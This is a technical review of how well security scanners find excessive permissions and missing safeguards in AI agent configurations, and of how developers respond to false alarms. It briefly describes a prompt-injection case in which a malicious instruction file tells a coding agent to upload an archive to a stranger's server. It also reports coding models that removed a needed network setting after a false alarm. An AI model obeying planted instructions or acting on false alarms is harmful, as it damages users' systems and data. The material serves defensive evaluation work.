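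An earlier version of the benchmark gave the model an F1 of only 0.659. The model had answered for all 1,187 configurations, but the program that read its answers rejected five of them because a tool's name did not match the list exactly, and counted the model as having flagged nothing in those five. One of them was an MCP server with 622 tools, 337 of them excessive, so a single mismatched name added 337 false negatives. The current version leaves the five configurations out of the model's score.

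### Precision at different base rates

The share of permissions that really are excessive is called the base rate. Let p be the base rate, r the scanner's recall, and f the share of needed permissions that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all permissions that the scanner correctly flags, and the denominator is the share it flags in total. If a method flags everything, r and f are both 1, so precision equals p and F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). At the benchmark's base rate of p = 0.43, F1 is 0.86 ÷ 1.43, or 0.601.

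The combined rules have a recall of 0.91 and wrongly flag about 66% of the needed permissions. If both rates stayed the same, the rules would give these results for 1,000 permissions:

| | 10% excessive | 60% excessive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excessive permissions found | 91 | 546 |
| False alarms | 590 | 262 |
| Precision of the rules | 13% | 68% |
| Precision of flagging everything | 10% | 60% |
| F1 of the rules | 0.23 | 0.78 |
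| F1 of flagging everything | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Flagging every permission in the second column gives an F1 more than three times that of the rules in the first column. A published F1 for a permission scanner is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of excessive permissions.

The rates r and f do change in practice. At the n8n base rate of 8.4%, the formula gives the rules an F1 of about 0.20, but they scored 0.411. To score that high, they can have wrongly flagged at most 26% of the needed permissions, compared with 66% in the pooled data. The formula shows how the base rate alone affects F1, so a team still has to measure r and f on its own kind of configuration.

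The base rate also depends on what one counts. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. It compared the database rights requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, classifying both as read, write or administration. In 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions asked for a higher level than the code appeared to need. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account even though the server only reads three tables of metadata.

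A scanner that flagged all of these servers would have a precision of 81.5% and an F1 of 0.90. But the 81.5% is a share of servers, and a server with many permissions is included even if only one is excessive. In *CatchBench*, 65% of the MCP servers have at least one excessive permission, while 49% of the individual permissions are excessive. Ma and colleagues also could not see queries that a server receives only at run time. If a server accepts any query the agent writes, its code may show fewer operations than its users need, so 81.5% could be somewhat too high.

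### A perfect score from the order of the list

On the InjecAgent configurations, a rule that flags every permission except the first finds all 510 excessive permissions with no false positives, for an F1 of 1.000. The rule uses only the position of each permission, not the task or the tool names. The language model and the keyword rules both scored lower, at 0.990 and 0.961.

This happens because the benchmark's developers used a program that wrote the user's tool first and the attacker's tools after it in all 340 configurations, and the released files keep that order. This is called label leakage, which means the input contains a clue to the correct answer that would not be there in ordinary use. A method trained on these files could learn the order and appear to understand permissions. The developers found the leak themselves and report it prominently.

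Shuffling the lists would remove this clue, but the attacker's tools come from a collection of attacks, so they may still differ from the user's tool in ways that a developer's superfluous tools would not. Similarly, the lists in the synthetic cases were shuffled, but the added permissions are still easy to recognise from features that the keyword rules already check.

### Unused in one run

The SWE-agent labels count a tool as unnecessary if the agent did not use it in the recorded run. But a tool for searching a large project may be unnecessary for one bug and essential for the next. *CatchBench* acknowledges that lack of use is only a proxy. On the SWE-agent data, no method beat flagging everything, which scored 0.574. The best keyword rule tied with it, and the language model scored 0.467. Some of the model's apparent false negatives may be tools that it correctly classified as necessary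 for the task but the agent happened not to use.

The labels can also be wrong in the other direction, because an agent can use a permission that it doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to rename a function. A malicious instruction file in the project tells the agent to upload an archive to a stranger's server before renaming it. If the agent obeys, it uses its network access, so a label based on use would mark that access as needed.

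The method runs the task with all requested permissions, then removes one and runs the task again from the same starting point. If both results pass the same tests, the task did not require that permission. In the example, the agent can still rename the function without network access, so the method reports that permission as unnecessary. It takes an average of 44 seconds and costs $0.22 per instruction file.

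Shi and colleagues used it to look for malicious instruction files, and it flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. This is good evidence that the method detects requests unrelated to a task, but the researchers did not use it to label ordinary permissions like those in *CatchBench*. Its results also apply only to the task tested. If an agent has two tools that can do the same job, the task will still succeed when only one is missing, so both will look unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

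### Models that label and models that judge

Two language models produced the labels for CrewAI, n8n and MCP, and the best-scoring method is a third language model. The developers kept the roles separate because a model would score too high on labels it had helped to make. A permission counts as excessive only if both labelling models flag it, so each of them automatically has a recall of 100%. On the 656 configurations available for this comparison, the labelling models scored 0.824 and 0.955, and the third model scored 0.703.

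Using a third model removes this direct advantage. But language models are often trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes about which tools an agent needs. If all three misjudge a tool in the same way, the benchmark counts the mistake as a correct finding. The keyword rules don't benefit from these shared mistakes, so part of the model's lead over them could come from the labels.

The two labelling models also disagreed often:

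| Source | Same verdict | Kappa | Excessive if both must agree | Excessive if one is enough |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CrewAI | 75% | 0.492 | 24% | 49% |
| n8n | 88% | 0.515 | 8% | 20% |
| MCP | 84% | 0.674 | 49% | 65% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates. For CrewAI, the two models disagreed on about 148 of 598 permissions. The benchmark counts all of these as needed, so flagging one is scored as a false alarm even though one of the models judged it excessive. If one model's vote were enough to count a permission as excessive, the precision of flagging everything on CrewAI would rise from 24% to 49%.

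The published figures also imply that one model labelled about 47% of the CrewAI permissions unnecessary and the other only about 26%, so they evidently applied different standards. For example, a research agent with a search tool might manage without a second tool for opening web pages, but it would probably do a worse job. Whether that makes the second tool excessive is a matter of judgement, and no human has yet checked the labels.

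A scanner and a separate audit can agree because they share a mistake. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) looked for problems such as unpinned packages and overly broad advance approval in 2,660 coding-agent setups. Its counts changed after the researchers corrected how they treated a documented exception to a permission rule, including in places where the scanner and a separate mechanical audit had agreed.

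### Results by source

*CatchBench* recommends reading the scores separately for each source, because pooling them gives large configurations too much weight. MCP servers are 12% of the configurations but contain 45% of the permissions.

| Source | Flag everything | Combined rules | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
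| InjecAgent | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reran the test and got identical output. The combined rules scored 0.06 to 0.26 higher than flagging every permission on four sources and slightly lower on MCP and SWE-agent. The rerun confirms the arithmetic, but it used the same labels. Zhao cautions that the scores don't show that the rules would find excessive permissions in a new deployment.

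The benchmark paper accepts only the CrewAI and n8n results as evidence about the methods themselves, and attributes the InjecAgent and synthetic results to how the benchmark's data was built. The SWE-agent result depends on the rule that counts unused permissions as unneeded, and the MCP result depends heavily on one server with 622 tools. With that server included, the best method beats flagging every permission by only 0.008. Without it, the language model leads by 0.104.

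Even the CrewAI result is weak evidence for the keyword rules. A rule that uses only position, keeping the first permission and flagging the rest, scores 0.446 there, almost the same as the five keyword rules combined (0.448). The score implies that 99 of the 300 permissions it flagged were excessive (33%), compared with 45 of the 298 in first place (15%), perhaps because developers tend to list an agent's main tool first. The language model scores clearly higher than both (0.518), although similar models made the labels, which may explain part of its advantage.

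The n8n result is more favourable to keywords. The position rule scores 0.106, less than flagging everything, so the order of the list doesn't explain the result. The excessive functionality rule alone scores 0.514, well above the language model. Adding the other four rules lowers the score to 0.411, because only 8% of permissions are excessive and most of the extra findings are false alarms. For templates like these, a team would probably do better to use the excessive functionality rule alone than all five. But n8n has only 46 excessive permissions, and the 95% interval for that rule's score runs from 0.355 to 0.642.

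## How do developers respond to false alarms?

The harm a false alarm does depends on how developers respond to it. If the keyword rules tested in *CatchBench* produce 100 findings, a developer who reads them all will find about 51 excessive permissions, while one who gives up after ten will find about five. Security researchers call this loss of attention alert fatigue. People who receive many warnings, a large share of them wrong or unimportant, give each new warning less thought, including the correct ones.

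The term bundles three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Developers dislike false alarms. Interviews and surveys can show this.
- Developers ignore tools that raise many false alarms. This takes a record of what they did with the findings.
- Developers therefore miss real faults. This takes cases in which a tool reported a real fault and a developer dismissed it because of earlier false alarms.

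*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) says that false positives cause alert fatigue and a lack of trust, so developers often ignore valid alerts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish et al., 2026) also says that developers tend to ignore false positives and so overlook genuine warnings. Neither paper tests this claim; both use it as a reason to study how well language models can sort warnings. The evidence is mostly older and concerns ordinary code rather than agent configurations.

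### Twenty developers on what annoyed them

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), spending 40 to 60 minutes with each. Sixteen worked at a large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. Most of them also ran a checker during the interview and explained what they were doing.

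All 20 thought that static analysis was worthwhile, but most had complaints:

| Topic | Developers with complaints, out of 20 |
|---|---:|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Changing the tool's settings | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 14 |
| Working with the tool as a team | 9 |

The fourth row covers long lists and poor layout as well as false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of its 14 developers objected to false alarms in particular. People who cite this study on false alarms often have those 14 in mind. Some participants felt that false positives would bother them less if the tool presented its results better. One had scrolled through a long list from FindBugs, a free checker for Java, and found so little context for each warning that he no longer wanted to use the tool.

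Many developers also wanted to suppress a single warning. With their tools, they often had to choose between seeing it every time and turning off the whole category, and one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn a category back on. Another wanted to record that a warning was harmless for now but would matter under certain conditions. An agent's developer might want to do the same for a warning about an email tool that has no approval step but can only write to a test mailbox.

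The interviews are good evidence that developers dislike poor output, and they include first-hand accounts of giving up on a tool. They don't show how often developers give up, because everyone in the study had used such tools, most participants came from one company, and nobody counted the warnings that participants ignored in their normal work.

### Google's effective false positives

Google had records of how developers responded to findings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, published in 2018, defines an "effective false positive" as a finding after which developers took no positive action. The usual definition of a false positive depends instead on whether the risk is real.

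A warning that an agent built with the OpenAI SDK has no step cap is wrong, because the SDK has a built-in cap. But if the developer responds by writing `max_turns=10` into the code so that colleagues can see the limit, the warning is not an effective false positive under Google's definition. A correct warning that `delete_file` needs no approval is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand the message and moves on.

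Google arrived at this view after three failed attempts to get its engineers to use FindBugs. In 2006, it ran the checker every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few people opened. Next, a small team went through the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog:

| | Warnings |
|---|---:|
| Reported by FindBugs | 9,473 |
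| Reviewed by engineers | 3,954 |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 |
| Fixed | 640 |

Engineers thought 44% of the reviewed warnings deserved a bug report, but they fixed only 16%. Google concluded that many of the warnings described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. In its third attempt, Google posted warnings as comments during code review, when colleagues read a change before it enters the shared code. It dropped this in 2011 when it replaced its review tool, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in FindBugs. This part of Google's account comes closest to showing that false alarms make people abandon a tool, but it is the team's own judgement, and the team also blamed inconsistent settings.

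Google's later system sets a different limit on effective false positives for each stage. Checks that stop the code from compiling must produce none, while checks that comment during code review may have a rate of up to 10%, because people expect review comments to be imperfect.

At Google, reviewers can click "Please fix" on a finding, and both reviewers and code authors can click "Not useful", which sends a report to the team that owns the check. Google turns a check off for repairs if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%. In January 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day, a ratio of roughly 5%.

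That ratio probably understates the problem, because a developer who reads a finding and ignores it doesn't click anything, although Google's definition counts this as an effective false positive. The 10% limit is a rule for deciding which checks to run, and it doesn't show when developers stop reading findings. It implies that at least 90% of findings lead to some useful action, and most published precision figures for agent checkers would fall short of that.

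### The same analysis at night and at code review

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, from 2019, reports that when Facebook introduced the analyser Infer, developers fixed almost none of the issues assigned to them, although the team introducing it believed that fewer than 20% of its findings were false. Infer follows values through several functions and files. At first, it ran once a night on the code of Facebook's Android app, and the team picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it.

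Facebook then had Infer comment on each change during code review. The analysis and its false positive rate stayed the same, but developers now fixed more than 70% of the reported issues.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first was that switching tasks takes effort. Someone who receives a report about old code has to stop their current work and figure out what that code does, whereas an author whose change is under review is already thinking about it. The second was relevance, since a nightly report may reach someone who never worked on the faulty code, while a comment on a change usually reaches the person who just introduced the fault.

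The two arrangements also differed in which code they covered. During code review, Infer normally reports only new issues, whereas the nightly run covered all the old code as well. Bugs in old code may matter less, because testing and use have already exposed many of the serious ones. Google found signs of this in a survey, where developers considered 74% of the issues that stopped their code from compiling to be real problems, compared with 21% of the issues found in code already in the repository. Part of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from reporting bugs that mattered more. Even so, a rise from almost zero to 70% is large, and false alarms can't explain it if their rate didn't change.

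The effect on safety can be larger than that of a better rule. If developers fix correct findings at a steady rate, then:

share of risks removed = recall × share of correct findings that developers fix

Developers might fix 5% of the correct findings that a scanner with a recall of 0.80 sends in a nightly list, which would remove 4% of the risks. If they fixed 70% of the correct findings from a scanner with a recall of 0.50 that comments during code review, they would remove 35%. These fix rates are illustrations based on Facebook's experience and may differ elsewhere.

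Facebook treats security findings differently. Its scanner, Zoncolan, sends them to the security engineer on duty, who can comment on the change if necessary. Security specialists also use a searchable list of all the findings, although a similar arrangement failed with ordinary developers. More than 80% of Zoncolan's reports lead to action, perhaps because reading them is part of the specialists' job. Facebook also tolerates more false positives for faults that could affect security or privacy.

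Amazon also shows findings at code review. Its paper *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* says the company checks that its rules are worth having because every recommendation takes up some of a developer's time.

### Real faults among the ignored warnings

If at least 80% of the 20 to 30 issues assigned to Facebook developers were real, the developers left at least 16 to 24 real faults almost untouched. This doesn't show that false alarms were the cause, because developers responded well to the same analysis when its results appeared at a better time.

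Developers sometimes reject correct warnings. In 2014, Google added a check for a function that fills values into a text template. The function accepts only the placeholder `%s`, and the check warned developers who had used other placeholders. About once a week, someone clicked "Not useful" and explained that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. The warning was correct every time. The team rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped.

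In this case, developers misread a message. Earlier false alarms may make such mistakes more likely, since a person who expects a tool to be wrong has less reason to work out what a confusing warning means. Researchers could measure this effect by giving similar developers the same correct warnings mixed with different numbers of false ones, then counting how many of the correct ones each group dismissed. Neither company's account includes such a comparison. There is fairly strong evidence that developers ignore warnings, but only indirect evidence that false alarms cause them to miss real faults.

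Developers can also miss a real fault because of a suppression, a comment or setting that tells a checker not to report warnings at a particular place in the code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 50.8% of suppressions are useless, meaning that the code has changed and they no longer hide any warning. These suppressions can still hide a correct warning later.

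When a warning is anchored in the wrong place, suppressing a false alarm can also hide a real problem later. Suppose a checker reports missing approvals at the agent, and flags `OpsAgent` even though its email tool has an approval setting. The developer suppresses the warning on that line. A month later, a colleague gives the agent a `delete_file` tool without approval. The warning would now be correct, but the suppression hides it. If the rule reported at each tool instead, the checker would still flag `delete_file` after the developer suppressed the warning on the email tool.

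### How many false alarms do developers receive?

Companies publish much lower false alarm rates than some benchmarks show. Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,325 of which contain no vulnerability. At least one scanner flagged more than 92% of the safe programs.

This doesn't mean that 92% of the warnings were wrong. The 92% is a share of the safe programs, and the scanners also flagged vulnerable ones. If they found every vulnerability, precision would be at most:

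1,415 ÷ (1,415 + 0.92 × 1,325) = 54%

The programs are also artificial. One stores a harmless value and an attacker's value in the same table, then takes out the harmless one and uses it in a command. Two of the scanners could not tell the values apart. Developers may seldom write code like this, and few teams would show people unfiltered warnings from four scanners. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms developers see at work.

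Companies can't easily measure their tools' false positive rate. According to Facebook, people would take too long to judge every report while the code keeps changing, so the company tracks how often developers act on reports and which known bugs its tools missed. A high action rate is reassuring, but a low one is ambiguous, as the nightly runs of Infer showed.

### A linter for server settings

The closest precedent for agent settings is infrastructure as code. Companies that run many servers describe the setup of each machine in scripts, and a program such as Puppet, Ansible or Chef applies them. Like an agent's configuration, these scripts mostly assign values to named settings, and whether a value is dangerous can depend on another file or on where the system runs. Here are three typical Puppet settings:

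```puppet
$bind_host    = "0.0.0.0"
$ssl_password = ""
$apturl       = "http://deb.debian.org/debian"
```

A linter could flag a setting that makes a mail server accept connections from any address, an empty password, and a software download over an unencrypted connection. But a mail server has to accept outside connections, another part of the script may set the password later, and the download address belongs to a well-known source of Linux packages.

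*The Seven Sins* (Rahman, Parnin and Williams, 2019) studied 1,726 infrastructure scripts and identified seven types of "security smell", such as passwords written in the script and unencrypted connections. The researchers' linter, SLIC, then found 21,201 of these smells in 15,232 scripts. They reported a precision of 99% for SLIC.

*Leveraging Practitioners’ Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) tested SLIC again on other projects. Two of the researchers first judged 502 warnings, about half sampled in proportion to how often each rule fired and the rest sampled equally from each rule. The team then filed 228 reports on GitHub to ask the projects' maintainers about the warnings. Maintainers answered 51, and 33 of the answers were clear enough to use.

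| Who judged SLIC's warnings | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original test | 58 | 99% |
| Reis and colleagues, proportional sample | 250 | 64% |
| Reis and colleagues, equal sample from each rule | 252 | 55% |
| Project maintainers | 298 | 28% |

The number of warnings in the original test comes from Reis and colleagues. *GLITCH* (2022), in which another team presents a competing linter, also reports much lower precision for SLIC than 99%, with an average of 60% and a recall of 72%. SLIC's precision was therefore more than a third lower when other researchers chose the scripts and labels, even before any maintainer gave an opinion.

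### Why maintainers rejected the warnings

The maintainers and the researchers judged different mixtures of warnings, but that explains little of the gap between 28% and 64%. The table uses the proportional sample for the researchers:

| Rule | Correct according to researchers | Correct according to maintainers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secrets in the script | 122 of 174 (70%) | 77 of 196 (39%) |
| Unencrypted connection | 9 of 29 (31%) | 1 of 73 (1%) |
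| Suspicious comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Four other rules | 18 of 25 (72%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

If the maintainers had accepted each rule's warnings at the same rate as the researchers did, SLIC's precision in their sample would have been about 59%. The other 31 percentage points must come from differences between the projects or between the judges.

Some of SLIC's warnings were matching errors. It searched for the names of weak encryption methods anywhere in a name or value, so it flagged `md5checksum`, a setting that holds a file's checksum. It also flagged `if has_key($userdata, 'env')` as a stored secret, although the line only checks whether some data has an entry called `env`. A better parser can remove such errors without any information about the project.

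In other cases, the flagged pattern was present but posed little or no risk. Usernames made up 48% of the "secrets" that SLIC found. A username is of little use to an attacker without a password, and one maintainer pointed out that the flagged account names appeared in the product's public documentation. SLIC also flagged every address that began with `http://`, including public package sources and services on the developer's own machine.

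*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), a follow-up to Rahman and colleagues' study, defines security smells as patterns that indicate a weakness and require further inspection. The paper counts a username or key in a script as a smell but not a vulnerability, because it may not be enough to cause a breach. A linter can therefore find smells with high precision even if most of its warnings describe no real risk.

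The follow-up also shows how the rule for unencrypted connections came about. The researchers collected lines of code that they considered examples of the smell and looked for what the lines had in common. The resulting rule is:

(isVariable(x) ∨ isProperty(x)) ∧ isHTTP(x)

The rule flags any variable or property whose value is an `http://` address. One of the example lines in its source material was `auth_uri='http://localhost:5000/v2.0'`. Because `localhost` refers to the same machine, this connection normally doesn't cross a network where others could listen in. The rule has no exception for this harmless case.

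The empty password is a misplaced anchor in the same sense as in agent configurations. Practitioners told Reis and colleagues that Puppet scripts often start with an empty value, as in `$ssl_password = ''`, and fill it in later. A rule that checks only the first assignment will flag the password even though it isn't empty when the server runs.

Judges may also disagree about the same line. Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that at least one of three inspectors dissented on 46.3% of the infrastructure smells in their study, compared with 1.6% of smells in traditional source code. Interpretations varied most for administrator accounts set by default, empty passwords and secrets. The two researchers who judged SLIC's 502 warnings agreed on 482 of them, but they were on the same team and may have shared a view of what counts as a risk.

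### Was 28% too low?

The maintainers' verdicts also have weaknesses. Each GitHub report contained about nine warnings, so the 298 warnings represent only 33 conversations, and a single reply such as "All false positives" could settle many warnings at once. Maintainers irritated by a report may have been more or less likely to reply than those who agreed with it.

Developers responded more favorably when Rahman and colleagues sent bug reports about 1,000 randomly chosen smells. The researchers received 212 responses, and the development teams agreed to fix 148 of the smells, or 70% of those with a response. The figure would be 15% if every unanswered report counted as a rejection, but many teams may not have read them.

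Part of the difference between 70% and 28% may come from the question developers were asked. A team can agree to tidy up a setting without believing that it was dangerous. One maintainer who answered Reis and colleagues agreed that some "to do" comments should not have been in the code, but denied that they pointed to a defect or weakness. By Google's definition, that warning would be useful if the maintainer removed the comments, even though it was wrong as a security finding.

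Reis and colleagues built a revised linter, InfraSecure, with help from maintainers and Puppet's developers. They report that precision rose from 28% to 83%, but most of this increase can't be credited to the new rules because different people judged the warnings. The 83% is based on the judgments of 131 practitioners, 117 of whom were paid participants from an online research platform. Each saw a short description and a piece of code, usually from someone else's project, so they lacked the knowledge that had led maintainers to reject SLIC's warnings.

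The scores for the first version of InfraSecure are more informative. On the researchers' proportional sample, it raised precision from 64% to 76% with the same judges and scripts. Practitioners' verdicts also put this version's precision at 76%, and later changes raised it to 83%. There is no figure for how maintainers would have judged the final version, but two project owners who received its warnings considered them irrelevant because their applications were not in production.

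The 83% also leaves out 34 warnings that practitioners were unsure about. With those included, practitioners confirmed 74% of the warnings. An unsure developer at work may well do nothing, which would make the warning an effective false positive.

Linters of this kind have since improved, but *IntelliSA* (2026) still describes both SLIC and its successor for Ansible and Chef as prone to false positives because they rely on fixed rules.

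### From server settings to agent settings

Checkers for agent configurations raise false alarms for the same reasons as SLIC. Both look for a pattern in one place and can miss a value set elsewhere or a circumstance that makes the pattern harmless. Earlier examples include the prompt that a CrewAI project keeps in Python and the web server that must accept outside connections because it runs in a container.

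The Puppet studies also give a reason to doubt precision figures that don't come from a project's own developers. For agent scanners, the people judging findings have mostly been the researchers who built the tool or experts who annotated a benchmark. They can tell whether a tool lacks an approval setting, but they may not know that the email account belongs to a test system or that a person already checks every order in another program. Maintainers would probably reject some findings that the researchers accepted. It is unclear whether precision would fall as much as it did for SLIC, because SLIC's rules were unusually broad and one of them caused a third of the false alarms.

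Maintainers can misjudge warnings too, and this may happen more often with agents. Most developers know what an empty password is, but fewer may know that a web page can contain instructions for a language model. A developer who doesn't know this could dismiss a correct warning about an agent that reads web pages and sends email. As with Google's text template check, a message that describes the attack step by step might persuade the developer to accept the warning without any change to the rule.

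The tests of agent scanners described so far measured whether findings were correct, but not how many findings a developer reads, how long each takes to check, or whether people stop using the scanner after a few wrong ones. A company that already shows agent scanner findings at code review could collect much of this from its own records if it logged which findings developers fixed, dismissed or left alone, and had someone who knows the project check a sample of the dismissed ones for real faults.

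Code review is a sensible place for warnings about agents because developers often write tools, approvals and step caps in code. But an agent can become more dangerous without any change to its repository. The operator of an MCP server may add a tool that deletes files, or a new version of a framework may change a default. No developer then has a change under review, so the finding arrives much like one of Facebook's nightly reports. If developers respond in the same way, many of these findings will go unfixed, so a team may do better to send them to a named person responsible for the agent's security.

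Applying Google's 10% limit to every agent rule would also make little sense. Warnings that an agent can make payments without approval may be worth a few minutes each to check even if half of them are wrong, while a warning about a missing step cap is not worth checking if the framework stops the agent after ten turns anyway. Facebook tolerates more false alarms about security and privacy for the same reason.

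Coding models may increasingly be the first to read warnings, and they can make the opposite mistake to a tired developer who ignores real warnings, by acting on false ones. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, models that received a false alarm about a network setting nearly always removed it, even though the web server needed it. A tired developer who ignored the alarm would have left the application working.

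## What reduces false alarms, and which real findings does it lose?

A checker can avoid false alarms by gathering more information before reporting, for example by following a tool's name to its definition or by reading the Python code along with the YAML. It can also discard findings that are probably wrong. Discarding takes less work, but some of the discarded findings will be real. Judging such a filter therefore requires both the share of false alarms it removes and the share of real findings it dismisses. Many studies emphasise the first figure and leave readers to work out the second.

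### Agent Audit's confidence scores

Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, sorts its findings into four tiers by confidence. A score of at least 0.92 means "block", at least 0.60 means "warn" and at least 0.30 means "info". The scanner suppresses anything lower. With the starting scores of 0.90 and 0.55 and the multiplier of 0.20 for a detected safeguard, findings land in these tiers:

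| Place of the finding | No safeguard detected | Safeguard detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool function | 0.90 (warn) | 0.18 (suppressed) |
| Other code | 0.55 (info) | 0.11 (suppressed) |

Multiplying a finding's score by 0.20 always hides the finding at that step. To stay above the 0.30 cutoff, it would need a starting score of at least 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.50, but the scale ends at 1. Agent Audit has more than 20 other mechanisms against false positives, and the finding could become visible again only if one of them later raised its score.

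A type check with `isinstance()` counts as a safeguard, even in a calculator tool like this one:

```python
@tool
def calculate(expression: str) -> str:
    if not isinstance(expression, str):
        raise TypeError("expected text")
    return str(eval(expression))
```

The check accepts any text, including text that deletes the user's files when `eval()` runs it. Judging from the paper's description, the scanner would suppress the finding even then, but the paper reports no test of such a case and the released code may behave differently. Agent Audit also has a separate rule for tools that run `eval()` without a sandbox, so it might still report the function.

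Type checks can prevent some attacks. For example, if a tool accepts only an integer as an order number, an attacker can't hide a database command in it. To use this information safely, a scanner has to look at both the type the code requires and the operation that follows.

The choice of threshold also affects whether a finding is blocked. In sample output from an older README by Zhang and colleagues, the "block" tier starts at 0.90 instead of 0.92. The lower threshold moves an ordinary finding in a tool function from "warn" to "block" on the same evidence. According to the paper, the developers set the thresholds from experience, not from a formal model.

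On the developers' synthetic test files, the system had a precision of 98.5% and found every fault. On their benchmark, its precision was 87% and it found 95% of the faults. Neither test compares results with and without the scores. According to the README, version 0.16 reduced false positives by 79%, but the README doesn't include the number of real findings lost.

### Asking a language model to sort the warnings

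A language model can read each warning with the surrounding code and decide whether to keep it. ZeroFalse, by Iranmanesh and colleagues, does this for warnings from CodeQL, which records the path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation. ZeroFalse collects the code along this path, including the functions the path passes through, and marks where the program might make the value safe. It then adds 10 to 20 short rules about the type of fault, some of which name operations that people mistake for safeguards. The model must base its verdict on this evidence alone.

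Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten models on the OWASP Benchmark and on OpenVuln, a collection of 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects. They treat a false alarm as the "positive" case, so their recall is the share of false alarms removed, and a precision below 100% means that the model dismissed real faults. For five of the models, the published percentages correspond to these counts on OpenVuln:

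| Model | False alarms removed, out of 35 | Real faults dismissed, out of 23 |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 70B version | 19 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5's result is excellent, but it rests on only 23 real faults, so the 95% interval for its loss rate extends to 14%. Precision, the share of dismissed warnings that are false alarms, is a poor guide to how many real faults a model loses. For gpt-oss-20b, precision was about 87% on both OpenVuln and the OWASP Benchmark. But the model dismissed 22% of the real faults in OpenVuln and only about 5% of those in the OWASP Benchmark, which contains many more real faults for each false alarm.

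OpenVuln is also easier than its total suggests. Two of the seven projects, Keycloak and JSPWiki, account for 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real faults. A filter that dismissed every warning from those two projects would remove 83% of the false alarms without losing a real fault. In the other five projects, only 6 of 29 warnings were false.

Iranmanesh and colleagues labeled a warning false if it didn't match the fix for a known vulnerability. A warning about a different fault that nobody had fixed yet could therefore count as a false alarm, and a model would get credit for dismissing it.

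When the prompt contained only the warning and a few lines of code around each step, GPT-5's F1 on OpenVuln was 0.62. The extra context in the full prompt raised it to 0.96 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 0.62 to 0.37, so a prompt that helps one model can make another keep almost every warning.

Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest using an aggressive filter first and a more careful one afterwards. That can save money, but the careful model can recover real faults that the first model dismissed only if it checks the dismissed warnings. If it checks only the remaining warnings, it may dismiss more real faults.

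### Agents that open other files

Xiong and Zhang let the model look for evidence itself. They gave warnings to three coding agents, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each running on three models. On the OWASP Benchmark, at least one scanner had flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs (98.3%, though the abstract gives "over 92%"). SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced this false positive rate to 6.3%, or about 83 programs.

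The same setup dismissed 314 of 1,411 real faults. If the scanners had flagged all 1,411, the filter would have changed their combined output as follows:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real faults reported | 1,411 | 1,097 |
| False alarms | 1,303 | about 83 |
| Precision | 52% | 93% |
| Share of real faults still reported | 100% | 78% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

F1 rises a lot even though more than a fifth of the faults have dropped out of the results. That may be a good trade for a team whose developers would otherwise ignore the whole list, but probably not for one that uses the scanner as its last check before a release.

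The losses depend heavily on the type of fault:

| Type of fault | Real faults dismissed |
|---|---:|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50% |
| Untrusted data stored as trusted | 77% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four types account for about 289 of the 314 losses. The filter dismissed 77% of the faults of these types but only about 2% of the others. Xiong and Zhang explain that the agent sometimes treated a warning as advice about good practice, or assumed a protection that didn't exist.

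A filter that does well on injection faults could still dismiss many real faults in agent configurations, though none of these studies tested warnings about agent settings. In an injection fault, the model can trace a value from an attacker to a dangerous operation. A weak encryption method or an insecure cookie is instead a setting that somebody chose badly or left out, much like a missing approval or step cap in an agent configuration.

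Opening other files helps with misplaced anchors. In one benchmark program, the code reads a setting called `cryptoAlg2`, with a weak encryption method as the fallback. The model on its own treated the fallback as the method in use and kept the warning. SWE-agent opened the properties file, found that it set a stronger method, and correctly dismissed the warning. In 51% of the 256 cases where the agent corrected the model's mistake, it had read at least one file besides the flagged program.

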